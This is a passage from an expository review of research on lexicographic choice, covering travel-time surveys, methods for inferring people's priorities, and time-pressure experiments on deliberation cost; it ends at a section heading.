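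Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, derived the necessary and sufficient conditions for a weighted sum over discrete attributes to represent a lexicographic rule. Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli (2019), in *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference*, summarise the sufficient conditions as a number system whose base changes from digit to digit, as with days, hours and minutes.

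Kohli and Jedidi also studied people's preferences among personal computers. Two thirds of their subjects used some kind of lexicographic rule, but only one in five used the standard one. The others fitted one of two variants that the paper introduces.

A holiday example in Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich (2009), *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences*, shows how much looser a lexicographic variant can be. Someone ranks six trips in this order: Spain by plane, Spain by car, France by plane, Italy by plane, France by car, Italy by car. The list "Spain, plane, France" produces this ranking because it orders single levels, often called aspects, instead of whole attributes. Neither "country first" nor "transport first" can produce it. This person never gives up Spain but does give up France for Italy in order to fly. A record of choices can therefore be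 fully lexicographic by aspects and still contain trade-offs between attributes, like the traveller's checklist.

### Finding the rule in the data

Finding the best-fitting order of aspects is hard because the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of aspects. *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference* (Yee, Dahan and colleagues, 2007) makes the search manageable. If some order fits a person's choices perfectly, it can be found by repeatedly adding any aspect that causes no contradiction until none is left. Otherwise, the algorithm looks for an order that contradicts as few of the person's pairwise rankings as possible. The number of new contradictions an aspect causes depends on which aspects come before it but not on their order, so the algorithm can build up the answer from smaller sets to larger ones. With 16 aspects, it considers 65,536 sets instead of about 21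 trillion orders, and it took under two seconds per person on a laptop of the time.

Yee and colleagues applied the algorithm to 339 students choosing among smartphones. In new sets of four phones, the lexicographic rule predicted the favourite 59.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for two standard weighted-sum models. On pairs of phones, the lexicographic rule was about as accurate as the other two models, at 74.5% compared with 74.3% and 73.7%.

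A lexicographic rule can predict people's rankings better than a weighted sum, even though a weighted sum can imitate any lexicographic rule. With 16 aspects, the imitation requires the largest weight to be at least 32,768 times the smallest, and statistical methods have trouble estimating such extreme ratios from a few dozen rankings. A weighted sum is also flexible enough to fit noise in the data. Better prediction therefore doesn't show that a lexicographic rule is a truer account of what people want, and Yee and colleagues say only that people rank phones *as if* they followed one.

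The same caution applies to the two-thirds figure from the computer study. In a 2004 draft, as Yee and colleagues describe it, Kohli and Jedidi fitted two weighted sums to each of 69 people's rankings, one with weights that halve at each step and one with unrestricted weights. For 67% of people, the model with halving weights didn't fit significantly worse. A test like this can miss a difference when the data are limited. Even with perfect data, it couldn't distinguish strict priorities from steep weights, because both models are weighted sums.

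Other studies differ on which kind of model predicts better. For 137 people shopping for tablets, Kohli and colleagues inferred rules that predicted choices substantially better than a standard weighted-sum model. Dieckmann and colleagues found the opposite with 142 people, who ranked 18 ski jackets and also rated them from 0 to 100. The weighted sum mispredicted 16.1% of new pairs in the ranking task and 15.2% in the rating task, compared with 18.7% and 20.3% for the lexicographic rule.

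The lexicographic rule was still the better model for 50 of the 142 people when they ranked the jackets. When the same people rated the same jackets in the same session, it was better for only 16 of those 50, and chance would give about 13. Part of this inconsistency is probably noise, because the two models were often close. But strict priorities should carry over between tasks, and for most of these people the lexicographic pattern didn't. This is more consistent with a procedure that people adapt to the task than with a fixed feature of their preferences.

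### Why no finite record shows that a priority is strict

If the traveller knows all the fares and never makes mistakes, accepting a slower, cheaper train even once proves that time doesn't have strict priority over money. No finite number of refusals can prove that it does, because refusals only set a lower bound on the value of a minute, and a traveller with a finite exchange rate slightly above that bound would have refused the same offers. The survey evidence on steep weights comes from much narrower ranges of offers than this.

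Refusals can still make strictness more likely, but how much depends on what the observer assumed beforehand. Suppose an observer starts with a 1% chance that the traveller has strict priorities. If not, the chance that a minute is worth more than r euros is 1/r, for any r above 1. If the traveller then turns down 10,000 euros for a ten-minute delay, or 1,000 euros a minute, the probability of strict priorities rises to

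0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91%.

Another observer also starts at 1% but thinks extreme exchange rates are less unusual, so the chance only halves with each tenfold increase in r. After the same refusal, this observer reaches about 7%. An observer who starts at zero stays at zero whatever the traveller refuses.

The same limit appears when people choose between whole policies. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who judges an automated decision rule, such as one for allocating kidneys, by several priorities. Each priority j gives a rule F a utility uⱼ(F), scaled so that no two rules differ by more than 1, and the rule's overall score is the weighted sum ω₁u₁(F) + … + ωₘuₘ(F).

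In a sum like this, weights proportional to 1, ε, ε², … can reproduce strict priorities if ε is small enough. Suppose that whenever two rules differ on a priority, they differ by at least δ. The higher priority then always decides the choice if δ > ε + ε² + …, that is, if ε < δ/(1 + δ). If the gaps can be arbitrarily small, no fixed ε works, and Debreu's problem returns.

The size of δ depends on what people are choosing between. If a priority measures the share of a million cases that a rule decides in a certain way, δ is one in a million, and ε has to be about that small too. In a single case, every yes-or-no priority has the same amount at stake, so ε = 0.4 is small enough to look strict. But someone with ε = 0.4 would accept a rule that does worse on the first priority in one case and better on the second in three cases, because 3 × 0.4 is more than 1. Asking about large batches of decisions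 can therefore reveal trade-offs that don't show up in single decisions. If the person refuses every such exchange, the upper bound on ε falls but never reaches zero.

Some priorities can't be detected from single decisions. In Flanigan and Si's example, two goods are to be divided between two people, and someone wants each person to get one. If asked only who should get the first good, they have reason to favour whoever won't get the second. The question doesn't specify who that is, so the arguments for the two people cancel out. Flanigan and Si prove that even unlimited answers to such questions are compatible with any weight on this priority from zero to just below one. They suggest asking people about their priorities directly and using the answers to interpret their choices.

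## Commuters who always chose the fastest or the cheapest trip

Governments deciding whether to build a road or a railway line put a price on the hours it would save travellers. Much of the evidence for that price comes from stated-choice surveys, in which people choose between hypothetical trips that differ in time, price and a few other attributes. Some respondents always pick the fastest trip, or always the cheapest, and so never make the trade-off that researchers want to measure. Killi and colleagues studied three Norwegian surveys and concluded that the main cause was that these respondents gave time or price a heavy weight, and the other trips offered too little in return to outweigh it.

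### Three Norwegian surveys

The surveys ran mostly online in 2002 and 2003. For the traffic-information survey, researchers recruited car commuters along the road during the morning rush hour, and 278 finished it. The Oslo survey asked 879 people about public transport. The third survey, in the small town of Tønsberg, had 1,105 respondents, including bus passengers and car drivers.

Each respondent first described a recent or typical trip. The software then created alternatives to it, usually by raising or lowering its time and price by 25%. One screen in the traffic-information survey offered a 33-minute drive for €1.80, or a 27-minute drive for €2.26 with less traffic information. Anyone who picks the faster drive pays 46 cents more to save six minutes, so they value time at €4.60 an hour or more.

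Respondents made choices in sequences of six or nine, and some of the attributes changed from one sequence to the next. Killi and colleagues counted a respondent's answers as lexicographic if the respondent chose the trip that was best on the same attribute throughout a sequence.

| Respondents | Choices per sequence | Lexicographic answers | Main attribute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car commuters, traffic-information survey | 9 | 21–24% | travel time |
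| Public transport, Oslo | 6 | 26–33% | price |
| Bus passengers, Tønsberg | 6 | 22–30% | price or avoiding a transfer |
| Car drivers, Tønsberg | 6 | 41% | parking fee |

Random clicking can't explain these rates. If the two trips always differ in price, someone choosing at random has a 1 in 64 chance of picking the cheaper one six times in a row, and a 1 in 512 chance of picking it nine times in a row.

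Far fewer respondents always chose the fastest or the cheapest trip across a whole survey than in a single sequence. In the traffic-information survey, where all three sequences included time and price, between 17% and 22% of respondents always chose the fastest trip in any one sequence, but only 8.3% did so in all three. A person who puts time strictly first would always choose the fastest trip, so unless people made mistakes, strict priority for time explains fewer than half of the respondents who looked lexicographic on time in any one sequence. In Oslo, 14% to 24% always chose the cheapest trip in a given sequence, and 5.8% did so in all three.

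Respondents could also say whether they "definitely" or "probably" preferred a trip. When Killi and colleagues counted only the "definitely" answers, the lexicographic share in the two public transport surveys fell by about half. Someone with a strict priority would have little reason to answer "probably".

### How small the offers were

The 25% rule determines which trade-offs a respondent can reveal. For a commuter whose usual trip takes 30 minutes and costs €2, the possible times are 22.5, 30 and 37.5 minutes, and the possible prices are €1.50, €2 and €2.50. When one trip is faster and the other cheaper, the times differ by 7.5 or 15 minutes and the prices by 50 cents or €1, so the price of an hour saved is €2, €4 or €8. If we ignore the third attribute, anyone who values an hour at more than €8 always takes the faster trip, and anyone who values it at less than €2 always takes the cheaper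 one.

If the usual trip costs P and takes T, the offers run from P/(2T) to 2P/T, so the highest is only four times the lowest, whatever the usual trip. A third attribute can add to the compensation, but the software doesn't necessarily show every combination. People with short or cheap trips also saw very small absolute differences. Four respondents in the traffic-information survey gave lexicographic answers on an attribute whose range they had called unimportant, and all four lived very close to work.

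In the third sequence of that survey, the researchers narrowed the range for time and price to 10%, because a pilot had shown that respondents would otherwise almost always ignore the traffic information. Both ranges shrank together, so the commuter in the example can now save three minutes for 40 cents at most, which is still €8 an hour. Steep weights therefore predict no change in how people trade time against price, but they do predict that traffic information, whose range did not shrink, will override time more often. Costly deliberation works in the opposite direction, because smaller differences make it less worthwhile to read every line.

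The share who always chose the fastest trip fell slightly, from 19% to 17%. That fits steep weights a little better, but the third attribute had also changed, from time in congestion to traffic information. Of the answers that always favoured the fastest trip, 66% now came from people who called the time difference "very important", down from 86–87% in the earlier sequences. Their ratings responded to the number of minutes at stake, as expected if people weigh amounts. The other third of these answers came from people who did not call the difference "very important", and such people lose little by taking a shortcut.

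### What respondents said about their choices

Before making any choices, respondents rated how important the difference between the best and worst level of each attribute was to them. In the traffic-information survey, 77% of lexicographic answers came from people who had called the range of the deciding attribute "very important", compared with 42% among respondents who traded off. For Tønsberg bus passengers, the figures were 72% and 39%. Parking fees decided most of the car drivers' lexicographic answers, and there the gap was smaller, at 77% and 60%. A programming error spoiled this question in Oslo.

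The ratings make it unlikely that many people picked an arbitrary attribute just to get through the survey. But anyone using take-the-best starts with the most important attribute, so a respondent who cares about price but doesn't bother to read it would rate time as very important, just as someone with a strict priority for time would. The ratings also weren't fully independent of the choices, because the software used them to decide which trips to offer.

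After the third sequence, respondents reported how many attributes had been decisive. In the traffic-information survey, 36% of those with lexicographic answers reported only one, compared with 12% of those who traded off. In Oslo the shares were 10% and 6.5%, and in Tønsberg 32% of the lexicographic group reported only one, about twice the share in the other group. Neither the Oslo nor the Tønsberg difference was statistically significant at the 5% level.

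Most people with lexicographic answers therefore believed that several attributes had mattered. Killi and colleagues take this as a sign that the offers were poorly balanced, so these people did consider price but it never changed their choice. This reading is reasonable and counts against the idea that they deliberately ignored everything else. However, people don't always know how they reached a decision, and the researchers acknowledge that answers given afterwards may be rationalisations.

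Respondents who named a single attribute also gave their reason. Between 55% and 86% said the other attributes were of little importance, and only a small fraction said they wanted to make the task easier. "Of little importance" could mean that respondents gave the named attribute a much larger weight, that they gave it strict priority, or that they judged the others not worth the effort of reading. Respondents may also be reluctant to tell researchers that they took shortcuts.

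### Fatigue and difficulty

If people simplify because they are tired, lexicographic answers should become more common as a survey goes on. The surveys took 25 to 35 minutes, and about a tenth of respondents gave up. Among those who continued, the share who always chose the fastest trip in the traffic-information survey fell from 22% to 19% and then 17%. In Oslo, the share who always chose the cheapest trip fell from 24% to 14% and stayed there.

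These figures don't support fatigue as an explanation, although the changing attributes make the comparison less clear and the most tired respondents may have dropped out. They are weaker evidence about the effort of deliberation in general, since reading a price can take as much effort on the first screen as on the last. The higher rates at the start could even mean that people simplified while learning the task. Killi and colleagues therefore say they can't rule out simplification in some of the answers.

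People's shortcuts may also change during a survey without producing a steady trend. In *Accommodating satisficing behavior in stated choice experiments*, Sandorf and Campbell (2019) studied Irish shoppers choosing between packs of chicken breasts. They allowed for 944 rules of the form "take the first option that is good enough", and let people switch rules during the survey. Only a minority kept to the same rule throughout, and weighing the attributes remained the dominant way of choosing. They also note that splitting a survey into shorter stretches makes changes visible but leaves fewer choices from which to recognise a rule.

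Respondents in the traffic-information survey who found the choices difficult were no more likely than others to choose the fastest trip every time. This does not rule out that some respondents compared only travel times to simplify a difficult choice. Someone who reads only the travel times probably finds the choices easy, and so might not report the difficulty that led them to do this.

### Income, distance and free time

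In the traffic-information survey, people with higher incomes were more likely to choose the fastest trip every time. People with longer journeys were also more likely to do this, but only in one of the three sequences. In the public transport surveys, people with lower incomes were more likely to choose the cheapest trip every time. Killi and colleagues see this as evidence that real preferences produced at least some of the pattern.

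Van de Kaa (2017), in *Establishing the relevance of non-compensatory choice algorithms from stated choice surveys*, extended this argument using two Dutch surveys from 1988 and 1997. The 7,147 respondents each made twelve choices between trips that differed only in time and cost. Nine per cent always chose the fastest trip and 2% always chose the cheapest. The share who always chose the fastest rose with income, and the trend line fell to about zero at zero income. Van de Kaa argues that people who truly disregard cost would do so at any income, so if strict priorities explained these choices, even among the poorest respondents some would always have chosen the fastest trip. The share who always chose the cheapest trip rose with free time in a similar way.

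Inflation created a small natural experiment because the 1997 survey used the same guilder amounts as the 1988 survey, although they were now worth about a fifth less. Saving time cost less in real terms, and more people always chose the fastest trip while fewer always chose the cheapest. Steep weights predict both changes, but people's values could also have shifted over the nine years.

Van de Kaa concludes that trade-offs can explain nearly all the lexicographic answers. The evidence against widespread strict priorities is fairly good, but it depends on extending a straight line to zero and on assuming that strict priorities are equally common at every income. The evidence also doesn't rule out costly deliberation. A saving of one guilder matters less to a rich traveller, so checking the price is less likely to be worth the effort. Moderate weights combined with a deliberation cost therefore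 predict the same income trend as steep weights.

### What a wider range can separate

Three commuters with the €2, 30-minute trip illustrate what a wider range would reveal. They correspond to Deciders A, B and C in the flats example.

- Anne puts time strictly before price.
- Bjørn values an hour at €6, but comparing two prices is as unpleasant to him as losing 15 cents.
- Cecilie values an hour at €10 and compares everything without effort.

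With the original 25% range, all three always take the faster trip. For Cecilie, 7.5 minutes are worth €1.25, and the slower trip never saves more than €1. For Bjørn, they are worth 75 cents. If the slower trip is equally likely to save 50 cents or €1, looking at the prices gains him 25 cents half the time, an average of 12.5 cents, but looking costs him 15 cents. When the times differ by 15 minutes, no price on offer would make him take the slower trip, so he doesn't look then either.

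Suppose the researchers widen the price range to 50%, so that the slower trip saves €1 or €2. Cecilie chooses the slower trip when it saves €2 and is only 7.5 minutes longer. Bjørn, if he knows the new range, chooses it whenever the times differ by 7.5 minutes, because he values that time at less than €1. Anne still takes the faster trip. The researchers can now tell Anne from the other two, but they can't tell Bjørn from Cecilie, because both have started to trade time for money.

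The researchers can separate those two by keeping the original range and making prices easier to compare, for instance by displaying the difference. If this cuts Bjørn's cost of comparing prices to 5 cents, he looks at them when the times differ by 7.5 minutes and takes the slower trip if it saves €1, while Cecilie's choices don't change.

| Commuter | Wider price range | Original range, easier comparison |
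| --- | --- | --- |
| Anne: strict priority | always the faster trip | always the faster trip |
| Bjørn: moderate weights, costly comparison | sometimes the slower trip, if he notices the change | sometimes the slower trip |
| Cecilie: steep weights | sometimes the slower trip | always the faster trip |

Killi and colleagues describe much the same two tests in a footnote, but their surveys included neither. Giving different groups different ranges would have helped them separate steep weights from priorities that apply up to some threshold, and varying the complexity of the choices would have helped them identify simplification.

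Even with both tests, a respondent who keeps choosing the faster trip may not be like Anne, because they might just weight time more heavily than the tests allow for. Someone who stopped reading prices after the first few screens may not notice that the prices have changed. Survey respondents also don't actually pay for the trips, so a larger saving on the screen may not make them try any harder.

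*Catching the Tail* (Börjesson, Fosgerau and Algers, 2012) tested a wider range of prices in Sweden than an earlier Danish survey had. In the Danish survey, the highest price for saving an hour was €25, and about 13% of respondents accepted it. Prices in the Swedish survey ranged from 50 cents to €50 an hour. Among its 1,317 car drivers, 87% to 93% turned down the faster trip at €25 an hour, roughly as in Denmark. Near €50, the share who turned it down was statistically indistinguishable from 100%. Only 1% to 2% of drivers always chose the cheapest trip.

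This is strong evidence that few of these drivers put time strictly before money, since a higher price would not have changed the choices of those who did. The comparison is between two countries, but their results agreed at €25, so it is unlikely that Swedes simply cared less about time. Börjesson and colleagues also cite a health survey by Cairns and van der Pol (2004), who adjusted the offers based on each person's earlier answers and almost eliminated the pattern. Neither result shows that the original respondents had been weighing everything, since larger stakes can also give people like Bjørn a reason to consider what they had ignored.

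However, travel time and money may be unusually easy to trade off against each other. Killi and colleagues mention a study by Cantillo and Ortúzar (2005) in which accident risk served mainly as a threshold that a route had to meet, while travel time and tolls mattered more in the trade-offs that followed. The transport economist Kjartan Sælensminde argued in 2006 that lexicographic choices do not imply lexicographic preferences. The travel surveys support that, but they provide little evidence about attributes such as safety, where a strict priority is more plausible.

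### Patterns that come from the survey

Changing the survey can also change how predictable people look. In *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments*, Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned Australians to different versions of surveys about carbon taxes, solar panels, flights and pizza, with 32 or 33 versions per topic and roughly 50 people per version. For each person, they checked whether some weighted sum of the attributes could predict every choice without error. Perfectly lexicographic choices pass this test, but so do consistent trade-offs.

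More people passed when they faced fewer choices or fewer options at a time, partly because a shorter record leaves less room for contradictions. The researchers still found these effects after adjusting for how often random answers would pass in each version. In the carbon-tax and solar-panel surveys, people also passed more often when the options differed on more attributes.

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that some designs make it easier to decide based on one or two attributes. Random assignment supports this, because preferences should be similar on average across versions. But their adjustment compares real respondents with people who answer at random, not with people who weigh every attribute and sometimes make mistakes. Some of the remaining difference could therefore come from the length and format of the record of choices.

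Other respondents may use a survey to make a political point. Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, analysed four surveys from Denmark, England and Australia. In one Australian survey about road pricing, 41% of commuters always chose the route with the lowest toll. Some of them may have been rejecting tolls on principle to influence policy. When the researchers added a fixed penalty for any toll to their model, the estimated extra toll commuters would pay to save an hour of free-flowing driving rose from 9.57 to 16.90 Australian dollars. In the other Australian survey, the same change lowered the estimate, so protest votes aren't a consistent explanation.

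### Dropping or keeping these respondents

How researchers treat lexicographic respondents can considerably change the estimated value of time. In the Danish survey, 16% of the 2,197 respondents always chose the cheapest trip and 6% always chose the fastest. Hess and colleagues estimated the average value of an hour with and without these respondents.

| Respondents left out | Value of an hour (Danish kroner) | Change |
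| --- | --- | --- |
| nobody | 37.92 | – |
| always cheapest | 56.12 | +48% |
| always fastest | 28.32 | −25% |
| both groups | 44.20 | +17% |

The right treatment depends on why people answered as they did. Bjørn and Cecilie give identical answers in the original survey, which imply that an hour is worth at least €8 to each of them. That is too high for Bjørn, who values an hour at €6, while the survey doesn't capture anything Cecilie would pay above €8. Killi and colleagues likewise say that simplification leads researchers to overestimate the value of the deciding attribute, whereas a narrow range can lead them to underestimate it.

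Hess and colleagues favour leaving such respondents out of the Danish data, partly because the model then fits better. That is weak support, because removing the people a model explains badly will often improve its fit. They also warn that dropping people too readily can discard genuine preferences, and that the causes are generally impossible to tell apart without follow-up questions. More than half of the Danish respondents were inconsistent in another way: they refused one price for saving an hour but accepted a higher one in another choice. With that much inconsistency, a single choice of the slower trip is weak evidence of whether someone has a strict priority.

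Börjesson and colleagues argue for keeping all respondents. They think the Swedish results show that the Danish respondents were expressing real values, mostly between €25 and €50 an hour, so dropping them would bias the average. By contrast, Campbell, Hutchinson and Scarpa, in *Lexicographic Preferences in Discrete Choice Experiments*, treat lexicographic answers in an Irish survey about rural landscapes as simple rules of thumb that distort estimates unless the model allows for them. Sandorf and Campbell likewise found that allowing for shortcuts changed what shoppers seemed willing to pay.

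When offers cover a wide range, researchers have much less need to choose between these treatments. With the Danish data, the average value of time could be arbitrarily high, depending on what researchers assumed about people who accepted €25. With the Swedish data, the average stayed between €7.00 and €7.20 an hour in both models when researchers moved the upper cut-off between €130 and €200, so a few extreme values no longer determine the result. A stable average could still be biased by respondents who skipped the prices, because their answers are included as if they had read the prices.

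## Sorting patterns against a deadline

The travel surveys left costly deliberation open as an explanation because none of them varied the effort of choosing while holding everything else fixed. *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* (Lindig-León, Kaur and Braun, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants always had the same goal, to sort patterns correctly, and only the time allowed changed. Their answers depended mostly on a single feature when they had one second per pattern, and on more than one when they had three or five seconds. A change in what people wanted can't explain this difference, because the experimenters had fixed the goal.

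### Three features in a grid of symbols

Each pattern was a grid of 36 squares, with abstract symbols in 25 of them. A pattern could contain up to three features, each a particular arrangement of four symbols, and the other symbols were distractors. The 16 participants pressed a key to put each pattern in class 1 or class 2. They learned which features went with which class from feedback after every answer. They worked in blocks of 50 patterns, with a deadline of one, three or five seconds, and an answer after the deadline counted as missed.

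| Feature | Class 1 patterns that had it | Class 2 patterns that had it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56% | 12% |
| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 62% | 100% |

Feature 2 is useless for sorting. Feature 1 is evidence for class 1. Feature 3 appeared in every class 2 pattern, so a pattern without it must belong to class 1. The best rule is to answer "class 1" if feature 1 is present or feature 3 is missing, and "class 2" otherwise. This rule sorts about 80% of the patterns correctly, compared with 72% for someone who looks only at feature 1.

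The two rules give different answers only when both features are missing. When a person has seen that feature 1 is missing, there is about a 13% chance that feature 3 is missing too, in which case checking it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Checking therefore adds about 0.13 correct answers on average. Anyone for whom the burden of checking outweighs this gain should stop at feature 1, just as Decider B stopped at the walk to work.

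Lindig-León and colleagues estimated how strongly each feature influenced the answers. Under the one-second deadline, the average weights were 1.4 for feature 1, 0.1 for feature 2 and 0.2 for feature 3. With five seconds, they were 7.4, 2.0 and −4.6. The negative weight means that feature 3 correctly pushed people towards class 2. The weights varied greatly between people (the standard deviation for the 7.4 average was 19), but the researchers saw the same kind of shift in most participants.

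The answers were also much noisier than Decider B's. People sorted 52% of patterns correctly with one second, 62% with three and 64% with five. Even with five seconds, the average participant did worse than someone who reliably spotted feature 1 and ignored everything else. Accuracy was lowest, at about the level of guessing, on patterns that lacked both feature 1 and feature 3, where the one-feature rule and the best rule disagree. The experiment therefore shows that people relied on one feature when rushed, but not consistently enough to produce a perfect lexicographic record.

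### One utility, two patterns of choice

To explain the shift, Lindig-León and colleagues used a model in which the utility never changes. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. The expected utility EU(x, a) of giving answer a to pattern x is then the probability that x belongs to class a. For a pattern with features 1 and 3, this probability is 0.74 for "class 1" and 0.26 for "class 2". A person without any limits would always give the more likely answer.

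The simplest version of the model adds one limit, on how closely the answers can follow the patterns. It measures this by the mutual information I(X; A), which is zero if a person's answers have nothing to do with the pattern and rises as the pattern becomes a better guide to the answer. The person maximises average expected utility while keeping I(X; A) below some bound. This is equivalent to maximising

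average EU − (1/β) × I(X; A),

where 1/β works like a price per unit of information. The best strategy at that price gives answer a with a probability proportional to

P(a) × exp[β × EU(x, a)],

where P(a) is how often the person gives answer a overall. If both answers are equally common, a β of 1.9, the average fitted value for the five-second deadline, produces "class 1" 71% of the time for the pattern with features 1 and 3. At 0.8, the value for one second, it produces "class 1" 59% of the time.

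This version predicts that people become less accurate under pressure, but it can't predict that they concentrate on one feature. Its predictions for a pattern depend only on the probability that the pattern belongs to each class. A pattern without features 1 and 3 certainly belongs to class 1, so however heavily the model penalizes deliberation, it answers "class 1" more often for that pattern than for one with both features, whereas the participants gave that answer more often for the pattern with both.

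The version that works gives each feature its own channel. Whether feature j is present (xⱼ) determines, with some noise, an internal impression of it (sⱼ), and the answer depends on the three impressions. The person now maximises

average EU − (1/β) × [I(X₁; S₁) + I(X₂; S₂) + I(X₃; S₃)] − (1/βᵤ) × I(A; S).

The terms in square brackets measure how clearly the person perceives each feature, and the last term measures how closely the answer follows the three impressions together. The penalty on information is the same for all three features, and nothing in the formula favours feature 1. The solution jointly sets how clear each impression is and how the person answers. When the penalty is small, perceiving both useful features is worthwhile. When it is large, the fitted model still tracks feature 1, but the impression of feature 3 fades until it hardly affects the answer.

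The average fitted β fell from 45 with a five-second deadline to 19 with a one-second deadline, so the penalty for each unit of perceptual information rose from about 0.02 to 0.05 correct answers. The same utility function therefore produces both the answers based on one feature and those based on several. The model also predicted held-out answers better than four alternative models did, although its advantage over the single-limit version was modest (p = 0.03).

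Lindig-León and colleagues inferred these prices from the answers instead of measuring them separately, the usual weakness of explanations based on deliberation cost. This matters less here because the researchers imposed the deadlines, and the fitted price rose under the shortest one. Neither the price nor accuracy differed much between the three-second and five-second deadlines.

The experiment shows that deliberation costs alone can produce choices based on one attribute, but not that they explain why a particular commuter always takes the faster train. Participants wanted correct answers because the experimenters had asked for them, and the features mattered only as evidence. Commuters care about time and money directly, and nobody tells them after each journey whether they took the right train. An observer who saw only the one-second answers and didn't know the instructions could equally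 well conclude that the participants like to put anything with feature 1 in class 1.

How far people narrow their attention also depends on the task. By the frequencies in the table, feature 3 alone would have given 69% correct answers, so with slightly different patterns people might have relied on it under the deadline instead. Lindig-León and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Oh and colleagues (2016), with deadlines from 2 seconds down to 0.7 seconds, in which people dropped the least useful features and kept combining the rest. In *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also had people classify targets under varying time pressure. The rules they extracted from people's decisions adapted to the time available and required far less searching through the features than an exhaustive search.

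### Where the method came from

Experiments like this go back to the 1980s, when Payne and colleagues combined their counts of elementary steps with time limits. In their simulations, a full weighted sum took 160 steps on average and a lexicographic rule took 60. The lexicographic rule achieved 90% of the weighted sum's gain over random choice when some attributes had much larger weights than others, and just under 70% when the weights were similar.

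With a cap of 50 steps, the order reversed. The weighted sum's score fell to between 12% and 28%, depending on the type of problem, while the lexicographic rule scored between 47% and 60%. The weighted sum evaluates options one at a time, so when the steps ran out it took the best option evaluated so far. The lexicographic rule compares all the options on the most important attribute first.

Payne and colleagues then tested whether people adapt in the same way. Sixteen students chose among sets of four gambles and could win up to $9.99. Each gamble had four possible outcomes, and all the gambles in a set shared the same four probabilities, which served as the attribute weights. Boxes on a screen hid the payoffs and probabilities, and the computer recorded which boxes a student opened with the mouse and for how long. Some choices had a 15-second limit and others had none. Another ten students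 did the same task with a 25-second limit.

| | No limit | 15 seconds | No limit | 25 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Time spent on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |

Both groups worked faster and opened fewer boxes under a time limit. Evidence that they changed their procedure is weaker. The researchers measured this with an index that runs from −1, for someone who always compares different gambles on the same outcome, to +1, for someone who always reads through one gamble at a time. A lexicographic rule implies values near −1. The 15-second limit moved the index from −0.22 to −0.28, a change that just missed statistical significance, and the 25-second limit didn't move it. Changing the probabilities had a larger effect. In the 15-second experiment, the index was −0.12 when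 the four outcomes were about equally likely and −0.37 when some were much likelier than others.

Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then concentrate on the more important information, and switch procedures only if that isn't enough. If so, an experimenter who sets a mild deadline and sees no change in procedure has learned little about whether deliberation costs matter.

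With practice, people can also choose better under the same deadline. In the first half of the 15-second experiment, students under the time limit achieved 33% of the possible improvement over random choice. In the second half they achieved 63%, about as much as without a limit. A deadline in seconds is therefore only a rough measure of deliberation cost.

In *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (1988), Bettman, Johnson and Payne tested whether step counts measure effort. They trained seven adults in six procedures and used software to enforce the order of steps. Step counts, with each kind of step weighted separately, predicted both how long the choices took and how much effort people reported. This supports using weighted step counts when the choice is presented in a table with a column for each attribute. It doesn't show that people would follow the same steps on their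 own.

### When take-the-best is the slower procedure

The simulations and the one-second answers both suggest that people under pressure fall back on a lexicographic procedure because it takes little effort, but Bobadilla-Suarez and Love found that this depends on the display. They taught each participant either take-the-best or tallying, which counts the attributes in an option's favour. Participants used seven invented economic statistics to judge which of two countries would have the higher national income. The two procedures gave opposite answers to every problem, so each answer showed whether a person had followed the procedure they had learned.

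In the first experiment, coloured ticks and crosses marked which country was ahead on each statistic, and the statistics appeared in a new order every time. Users of take-the-best needed at most three of the seven statistics, but they had to find the right ones. They followed their procedure much less often with a two-second limit than without one, while the tallying group did about equally well either way. Take-the-best was also harder to learn. The researchers excluded 26 of the 99 people in the take-the-best group, mostly for mistakes during practice or missed deadlines, compared with one of 107 in the tallying group.

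A second experiment, with 194 new participants, listed the statistics in order of importance and replaced the coloured marks with words such as "better" and "worse". This time the tallying group was slower and suffered more under the deadline. Each procedure needed the same amount of information as before, but the new format changed how easily people could find it and add it up.

People in these experiments followed instructions, so the results show how hard each procedure is to carry out, but not which one people would choose. Tallying also ignores how much each attribute matters, so the results don't show that a full weighted sum is easier than take-the-best, though it may be in some settings. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* raises the possibility that the brain forms weighted averages in parallel, as an artificial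 neural network does. In that case, counting steps one by one overstates the effort involved.

Ordinary decision speed doesn't settle which explanation is right either. In *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions*, people whose choices fitted take-the-best decided faster than others in three conditions but more slowly in a fourth, which used pictures.

We therefore can't assume that the lexicographic procedure takes less effort. Suppose the railway's website shuffles the rows for time, price, changes and comfort every day and marks the better train in each row with a green tick. A commuter in a hurry may find it easier to count ticks than to look for the travel time. If that commuter still picks the faster train every time, saving effort is a less convincing explanation than it would be on a site that prints the travel time in large type at the top. A researcher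 who wants to explain lexicographic choices by the effort of deliberation needs to measure how hard each procedure is on the display people used.

A deadline can also change which attribute people consider first. *Attribute latencies causally shape intertemporal decisions* reports an experiment in which people chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Its analysis of mouse movements indicated that time pressure led people to start processing one attribute before the other. People who already tended to process the amount before the delay did so even more under pressure, and they chose the larger, later sum more often. A commuter whose preferences stay the same might look at the fare first when rushed and at the travel time first when relaxed, and so produce two different one-attribute patterns.

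When people choose what they like, their preferences may change. Lindig-León and colleagues cite Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), who found that people under time pressure were more likely to choose risky gambles. An experimenter can hold the goal of sorting correctly constant, but can't be sure that a taste for risk or for fast trains will stay the same.

### Costs that remain without a deadline

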